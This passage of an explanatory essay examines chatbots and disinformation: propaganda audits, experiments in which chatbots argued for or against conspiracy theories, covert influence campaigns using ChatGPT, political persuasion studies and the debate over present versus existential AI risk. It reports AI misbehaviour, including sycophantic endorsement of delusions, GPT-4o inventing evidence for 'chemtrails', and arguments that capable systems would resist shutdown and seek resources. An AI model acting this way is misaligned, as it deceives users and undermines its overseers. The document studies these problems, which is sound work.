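and neutral questions alone would give 5%. The same chatbot could therefore produce both headlines.

The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. The second test left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, some of which may have done worse.

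Wording can't fully explain the different results, though, because both teams asked, "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" In NewsGuard's test, four of the ten chatbots repeated this false story and cited Pravda. In the later test, only Grok cited Pravda, in six of its eight answers. Perhaps the companies had reacted to the publicity, or NewsGuard's report had helped to fill the data void.

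All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from five of the 13 questions, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. For three of those questions, Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers. Repeating a question eight times shows how consistent a chatbot is, but 13 questions is still not a broad sample.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids and find little evidence of grooming, because the citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure claims. They argue that if Pravda were trying to exploit these voids, it would concentrate on niche stories instead of translating everything. This is a fair point about intent, but Pravda publishes 3.6 million articles a year and will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, and the user gets the same wrong answer under either.

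### Newer audits and the comparison with search engines

NewsGuard also regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that they repeated 18% of the claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, as chatbots gained live web search, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. The share they answered correctly must therefore have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Among only the prompts they answered, the false share rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%. By January 2026, the false share of all prompts was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

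In July 2026 NewsGuard and NPR tested six chatbots on 15 newer falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, using one neutral and one leading question for each and no malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The three audits of state propaganda compare as follows:

| Audit | Chatbots | Prompts | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | Neutral, leading and malign | 34% repeated the claim |
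| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Neutral | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | Neutral and leading | About 25% failed to debunk it fully |

The failures in the last row include "muddled" answers. When asked whether Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misled.

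NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot only if it did not challenge the claim at all. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. People who switch from ordinary search to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods, while those who read only the AI summary may see more.

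### How often users ask, and what they believe

None of these audits measured how many people are misled. That depends on

people misled = people who ask × share of false answers × share who believe the answer and would not have believed the claim anyway

and the audits estimate only the middle term. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alyukov and colleagues also think that users are unlikely to encounter such content under normal conditions. The uncertainty is enormous. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked such a question each week and a quarter got a bad answer, there would be 30,000 bad answers a week. If one in a million asked, there would be 300. AI companies could settle this by publishing aggregate figures, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest.

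Survey figures set only a rough upper limit on how many people get false claims from chatbots. In 2025, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants to get it, as did 15% of those under 25, according to beSpacific. Most of their questions presumably had nothing to do with Russian propaganda.

Audits also can't show how a false answer affects the reader. Someone who asks why Zelensky banned Truth Social probably already believes this false claim, so a wrong answer mostly confirms it. A wrong answer to a neutral question could mislead someone who didn't already believe the claim. Leading questions may therefore raise the measured error rate more than the number of newly misled people, although a wrong answer still fails to correct those who already believed the claim.

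Most audits ask each question in a new conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user instead kept repeating the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

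### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments can show whether people believe what a chatbot writes, and the best-known ones test whether chatbots can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation lasting about eight minutes in total. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about something else.

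On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the team questioned participants from the first experiment again after two months, the effect had not faded. Most people who had discussed their theory with the chatbot became less sure of it without giving it up. Straight after the conversation, about a quarter no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2% of the control group.

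The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper because the team had applied its participant-screening rules inconsistently, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. Later work supports the finding. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most versions worked. Chatbots also seem to reduce belief in emerging theories, which few reliable pages cover yet, according to Uko (2026) in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

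### Talking people into them

The same method can also instil false beliefs. For Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot with instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. Average belief changed as follows, in points out of 100:

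| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +14 | −12 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +12 | −13 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +5 | −11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16 | −25 |
| Grok 4 | +21 | −19 |

False claims were on average about as persuasive as true ones, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot can mislead undecided people. The evidence is weaker for people who firmly reject a theory, because the experiments excluded them.

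When another chatbot rebutted the false claims immediately afterwards, it more than reversed the effect. In the first experiment, belief ended about six points below where it started. But outside a laboratory, people who have been misled seldom get an immediate, personal correction.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote theories by about two-thirds. In some conversations, it gathered true facts and argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. In others, it still persuaded people by choosing true facts that gave a misleading impression, much like the truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. A fact-checker who examined each statement separately might find no errors.

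A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracies and usually argued against them. Belief in the conspiracies fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Companies can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though the makers of the other three had not.

People were also more careful about sharing claims than about believing them. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about nine points, and chance could explain the increase.

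## How influence campaigns use language models

The people in Costello and colleagues' experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but a propagandist has to find people who will listen. An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what a population believes or does, and a covert campaign also hides who runs it. Governments ran such campaigns long before LLMs existed. An LLM makes some of the work much cheaper and leaves the rest almost as hard as before:

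| Step | The task | What an LLM does to the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Produce articles, posts and comments | Cuts it sharply |
| Translation | Make them read naturally in the target language | Cuts it sharply |
| False identities | Invent authors or citizens and keep them consistent | Cuts the cost of biographies and messages, but accounts and reputations still take time or money |
| Distribution | Get the material into feeds and publications that people use | Changes little, unless good writing wins over an editor |
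| Reaching an audience | Get people to notice it and read it | Changes little |
| Changing minds | Persuade those who read it | Cuts the cost of conversation, because nobody has to type each reply |

In 2024, after OpenAI had shut down several covert campaigns, its investigator Ben Nimmo said AI helped the operators write more and translate better. But it did not solve their main problem, which was getting the results to people in a way that seemed credible, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

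### What cheaper writing has changed

LLMs could write persuasive propaganda even before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI describes an experiment that compared Americans' reactions to articles from real foreign campaigns and to articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers concluded that a foreign government could use such a model to write persuasive propaganda. But one of them, Josh Goldstein, warned in ISPR's *Study* (2024) against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI.

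*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 23,000 DCWeekly.org articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI. BBC journalists and researchers at Clemson University had exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. After the switch to AI, output doubled and the articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

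The operators chose when to adopt AI and may have hired more people or received more money at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. The result also concerns how much is published, not how many people read it. If a site publishes twice as many articles for the same number of visitors, each article gets half as many readers on average.

Some influence campaigns hardly need language models to write their articles. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's operators had copied 34 of 36 sampled articles from elsewhere, according to Paganini (2026) in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. If a fake institute needs articles only to look active, copying them is even easier than generating them with an LLM.

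### The Russian and Iranian operations

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had got further than most. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Local employees wrote much of its material without knowing that they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

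The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

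The operators said that in one hoax they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Using an LLM to draft the letters to the schools would have saved the operators an afternoon at most.

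The Iranian campaign relied more on ChatGPT. Its operators invented seven journalists and used the chatbot to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would publish.

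OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few get above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings don't measure changes in opinion, and they are only a rough guide to reach. A nervous government may deny a rumour few people have heard, and most of an outlet's 2 million followers will never see a particular article. The operators' own reports are even less reliable. According to NPR, the Russians sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

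OpenAI can also investigate only the campaigns that use its products, so its reports won't include a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. That conclusion fits the evidence, but it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company sells the tool.

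### How far a conversation can move political opinions

Two papers published on December 4, 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots can change political opinions. The larger, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, then talked to an LLM instructed to persuade them of a particular view. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

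The average version moved people by 9.4 points. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. A ten-point shift could come from everyone becoming slightly less sure, rather than from one person in ten changing sides.

The researchers also compared ways of making an LLM more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
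| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | +0.4 |

This reward model predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind, not how much a rater will like it. At each turn the LLM wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist with modest resources could therefore avoid the big companies' safeguards without losing much persuasive power.

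Tailoring messages with personal data made them only slightly more persuasive, although many people worry about propaganda that does this. The amount of information mattered more. Conditions in which LLMs made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims. The average version made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

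The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A propagandist who wants only to win an argument may therefore have little reason to lie or to correct the model's errors.

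In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate support, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates.

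Lin and colleagues report that these effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In Nature Asia (2025), two political scientists suggest that imbalances in the information the models contain lead to this unevenness.

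An LLM may also argue better than the people a campaign could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, with the winners of a persuasion tournament and with elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Why paid participants differ from voters

These experiments tested people who were already paying attention. Participants in the British experiments received a fixed fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they evidently found the conversations tolerable. However, they had already set aside time for a paid survey, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected message about housing policy can delete it.

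A campaign's effect on a whole electorate depends on

average change = share who have the conversation × change per person × share of the change that lasts

Suppose that 2% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot a month before an election. (This share is invented.) If each moves by ten points and 40% of the change lasts, the average on election day will have moved by

0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points out of 100

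Even this estimate may be too high. People who choose to talk to a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate, and an opponent can run a chatbot too. But a campaign might concentrate on a few thousand undecided voters in a close race.

Conversation also takes a lot of attention. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model (about ten points against seven), but the average conversation took nine minutes, while the message takes about one minute to read. A campaign that struggles to hold people's attention might do better with the message.

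Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A covert campaign would hide this, and the experiments don't show whether hiding it would make the campaign more effective. People might be less guarded with someone they take for a neighbour, or they might ignore a stranger who starts talking about politics.

### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

In campaign advertisements for the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI appeared mostly in the images and video, which come from image and video generators rather than LLMs. An LLM may have written some of the scripts, but the persuasion experiments used text, so they provide little evidence about how such ads affect viewers.

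Spending on political ads made or enhanced with AI rose quickly during the 2026 midterms. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 such ads, up from 33 in May. By mid-October the project had found 220, on which advertisers had spent at least $137 million, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

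The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000. Advertisers had spent more than $7 billion in total on the 2026 elections by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of that total. The real share may be higher, because nobody can recognise every use of AI.

In September, 69% of the ads that the project identified did not disclose their use of AI, and these ads accounted for 78% of the spending. By October, the share of videos without a disclaimer was above 70%, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Federal law does not require disclosure, and state laws vary. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

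Undisclosed use of AI is not always disinformation. A campaign that generates a picture of a factory instead of buying one misleads nobody about a candidate, but a deepfake can show a candidate making a speech they never made. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), quoting The New York Times, describes ads that show opponents beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton. These ads fall between the two cases, because some viewers will take the scene for a real meeting and others for a cartoon. Indian creators interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* said they often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risk and partly because they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them.

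The ads' effect on votes is much less clear than their cost. The headline of Javaid (2026) is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans, who ran most of the ads, lost many races, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. But these results can't show that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Only a randomised comparison could measure the effect, and nobody appears to have published one for these ads. The best guess is that the effect was small, as it usually is for video ads.

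### Whether supply or demand limits disinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that a shortage of false material never limited disinformation. The internet already contains far more of it than anyone could read, most people pay little attention to it, and those who want it can easily find it. On this view, doubling the supply barely changes how much people consume.

Several campaigns fit this account. The Iranian operators could generate as many comments as they liked, but hardly anyone responded. Meta called the Russian campaign Doppelganger the most aggressively persistent covert operation from Russia since 2017, but found that real users did little to spread the campaign's fake news outlets, according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*. In 2026 a Chinese network used ChatGPT in a campaign against American data centres. OpenAI's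 *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the network's material reached a meaningful audience.

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, warn that AI could run large numbers of coordinated personas, each with its own memory and style. These personas could join an online community, take part in ordinary conversation and gradually make an opinion look popular by agreeing with one another. If this worked, they would create some of the demand for that opinion themselves, because people are more likely to adopt a view that others in their community seem to share. Their replies would also help spread one another's posts, since many platforms promote posts that attract replies.

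An LLM reduces the labor needed for such a campaign far more than the labor needed to publish articles. A million nine-minute conversations would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 full-time employees, but software could hold them all in a day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that some campaigns already hold automated conversations with the public.

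So far, the evidence favours Simon, Altay and Mercier on mass-produced articles and comments. It is much weaker on personas, because investigators are more likely to notice a network that posts the same slogan 500 times than one that spends a year discussing football before it mentions an election. But the lack of known successes is not evidence of hidden ones, and personas would still need to get people to talk to them.

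The Iranian articles don't fit either explanation well. They reached readers without many personas and without overcoming much public resistance, because the operators only had to convince a few editors. Fluent English helped them do that, so making the articles easier to write also helped somewhat with distribution. Outlets that accept unsolicited articles could make this harder by checking that each author exists. That wouldn't affect personas on social media, where only the platforms can see which accounts share a device, a payment method or a suspiciously regular schedule.

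## The argument that serious harm needs no general intelligence

People who argue that AI does serious harm without being generally intelligent often want to establish more than that. Their argument can contain four claims:

- **Harm:** chatbots already in use cause serious harm.
- **Sufficiency:** they can do so without general intelligence.
- **Priority:** these harms deserve more attention than the risks from future systems.
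- **Distraction:** talk of future risks draws attention away from present harms.

Someone can accept the harm and sufficiency claims and still reject the other two. Kitchen fires kill people without any earthquake, but a city can't conclude from this that it should spend more on smoke alarms than on earthquake-proof buildings. That also depends on how likely an earthquake is, how many people it would kill and how many lives each kind of spending would save. The city also can't conclude that people who worry about earthquakes neglect their smoke alarms unless it studies what those people do.

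Randomised trials provide strong evidence that current chatbots can cause false beliefs and lost learning. For psychosis and suicide, the evidence is mostly case reports and lawsuits, so if only these two harms count as serious, the claim that serious harm needs no general intelligence is likely but unproven.

### Why modest abilities are enough

A chatbot writes fluently, so its false statements sound like its true ones. It is available all night, many users trust it enough to follow its wrong answers, and companies train it partly for human approval, which can reward agreeing with users. None of these conditions requires a chatbot to have the full range of human abilities. Disinformation requires even less, because a propagandist mainly wants cheap text. GPT-3, released in 2020, could already write persuasive propaganda.

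The simulation by Chandra and colleagues is the clearest illustration, because its chatbot can't reason or hold a conversation but can still make simulated users almost certain of something false. Real people are harder to mislead, but many of the real cases also involved models far weaker than later ones. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in 2023, and most of the chatbot messages in the delusion logs that researchers could trace to a specific model came from GPT-4o.

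A system's total harm also depends on how many people use it:

total harm = users × extra cases per user × severity of each case

With invented numbers, two systems that cause equally severe cases might compare as follows:

| | Users | Extra cases per million users each year | Cases each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brilliant but little used | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mediocre but popular | 1 billion | 5 | 5,000 |

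The brilliant system is 200 times as dangerous to each user, but the mediocre one does 500 times as much harm in total. However, the equation covers only harm that begins with someone using the system. A system that escaped its developers' control could harm millions of people who had never used it, so we can't use the equation to estimate that danger.

Whether GPT-4o is an example of serious harm without general intelligence depends on what "general" means. It is an example if the word means having the full range of human cognitive abilities, because GPT-4o falls well short of that. A sceptic could reasonably reply that GPT-4o was already fairly general, since chatbots can reinforce delusions of every kind only because they can talk about almost anything. A chess program can beat every human player but can't reinforce a man's belief that his mother is spying on him. If being able to converse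 on any subject is enough to count as general, GPT-4o is not an example.

### What newer models change

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so current models can no longer be called weak. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that we can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

This objection doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which is about how much capability is enough to cause harm. If GPT-4o contributed to a death in 2025, the release of a better model in 2026 doesn't change how capable GPT-4o was. But the claim's supporters need the cases involving older models, because harm from a model that many people would call generally intelligent can't show that general intelligence is unnecessary.

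More capable models could do more harm or less. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user already believes. But companies can train against sycophancy, and in DelusionEval a model's size did not reliably predict how often it endorsed delusions. New abilities could also take away users' chances to reconsider. Sharma and colleagues found users who had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send them. Those users still had to press "send", but an AI agent could send the messages for them.

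The advance matters more for the priority claim, because it weakens the argument that risks from powerful AI are too remote to worry about.

### Whether present harms deserve priority

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Three days later, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", misleading synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), "Ignoring active harms right now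 is a privilege that some of us don't have."

These harms are a good reason to act, but that doesn't show they should take priority over everything else. Gebru and colleagues' case for priority also rests partly on their view that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter were imaginary, which is hard to defend now that AI competes with people at many intellectual tasks. Their concerns about workers and corporate power don't depend on that view.

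Researchers who stress future catastrophe usually point to its scale and the difficulty of undoing it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning, which they associate with Bengio among others. It is hard to specify what we want an AI system to do. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. If the system became far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

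Scale alone doesn't settle the priorities either, because it also matters how much good the next dollar would do. Suppose that $1 million spent on better crisis safeguards prevents ten deaths. (This figure is invented.) The same money spent on preventing human extinction would save more of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

10 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 million

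That reduction seems tiny, so people who expect catastrophe think the money would easily achieve it. But nobody can measure a change of that size, and a badly chosen project might achieve nothing or increase the risk. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the arguments for catastrophe can also make present problems, including poverty and disease, relatively more attractive to work on.

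The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates of AI risk have no good basis because there are no similar past events or precise models to derive them from. They expect AI to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. On that view, inequality, job losses, the erosion of trust and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover. They call a takeover by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

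The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its members object that the erosion of social trust is speculative by the same test, because nobody knows whether AI will strengthen or weaken trust. The objection is sound and also applies to chatbots. Nobody has established that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic, and further research could settle that too. Whether a risk is speculative therefore depends on the evidence for it, and some harms attributed to current systems would count as speculative.

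Forecasts of AI's social effects have also been poor. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not appeared by September 2025. They conclude that society should prepare to respond to harms it can't foresee. Their own forecasts may not fare better. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since proved more persuasive than champion debaters, though changing people's opinions is easier than getting them to act against their interests.

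The two camps disagree less about what to do. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project jointly recommend independent audits, whistleblower protection and more openness about safety measures. An auditor could test the same model for both sycophancy and dangerous abilities. A review in Jotwell, a legal scholarship journal, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

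Some policies involve a trade-off between risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour freely available models because these spread power more widely, but they acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who cares only about present harms would face a similar trade-off, because a propagandist can run a freely available model without any company's safeguards.

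### How smaller harms might add up

The philosopher Kasirzadeh argues that it is a mistake to contrast present harms with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

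Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have left people poor and distrustful when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer believe official information, so they can't agree on a response, and riots and then wars follow.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the worldwide disruption of COVID-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of the systems it disrupted recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor are also interested in gradual harm but think it is unlikely to be existential.

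Some of the chatbot harms fit this account better than others. Disinformation could plausibly weaken a society's response to a crisis, and so could the loss of skills if people had to run a hospital or a power grid without AI. A suicide linked to a chatbot is a terrible loss, but it doesn't make a power grid more fragile, and people who care about such suicides should not have to argue that the deaths threaten civilisation.

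Sharma and colleagues suggest another route from individual conversations to large-scale harm. Before AI competes with people directly, they expect people working with AI assistants to outcompete those working alone. If the assisted workers also let the AI make their value judgments, more and more of the economy could drift away from what people care about. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed in that time, so the trend may not reflect ordinary use.

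Catastrophic harm may not require general intelligence either. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways existing kinds of AI could worsen other threats to humanity, and Swoboda and colleagues discuss the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons. Someone who accepts that chatbots can cause serious harm without general intelligence therefore has no reason to assume that catastrophic risks require AGI.

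### Sycophancy as an early failure of alignment

Alignment is the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls sycophancy one of the most widely documented alignment failures. Developers want honest replies but train models partly for approval. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes approval-seeking as an objective that alignment training itself produces, and argues that better instructions won't remove it.

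If this is right, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones share a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, connect the two concerns in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025). They call the harm to users tragic, but their main concern is that a chatbot can explain why flattering a delusional person is dangerous and then do it anyway, even after its developers have tried to stop it. They argue that nobody should give great power to a man who did the same to his friends, even if his friends would have become ill without him.

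Yudkowsky and Soares's argument avoids the difficulty of proving that chatbots cause psychosis, because it rests only on the chatbots' replies, and researchers have collected thousands of those. But it would be hard to refute, which is a weakness. In August 2025 they treated the persistence of sycophancy as evidence that companies can't control what their models learn. They also predicted that companies would eventually suppress most of the problem without removing its underlying cause. Some newer models do endorse delusions far less often. If the theory is consistent with sycophancy both persisting and declining, sycophancy alone is weak evidence for it.

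The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also looks partly like an ordinary product decision. OpenAI's standing instructions to the model at the time included "match the user's vibe", according to the text Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, so to that extent the model was doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, whereas the future systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear would resist correction.

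The term "sycophancy" is somewhat vague, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not clearly distinguished it from personalisation, or adapting replies to the user. Still, a chatbot that endorses a dangerous delusion is clearly not behaving as its users or developers would want on reflection. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, agree in the joint text that alignment is unsolved for current systems.

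### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

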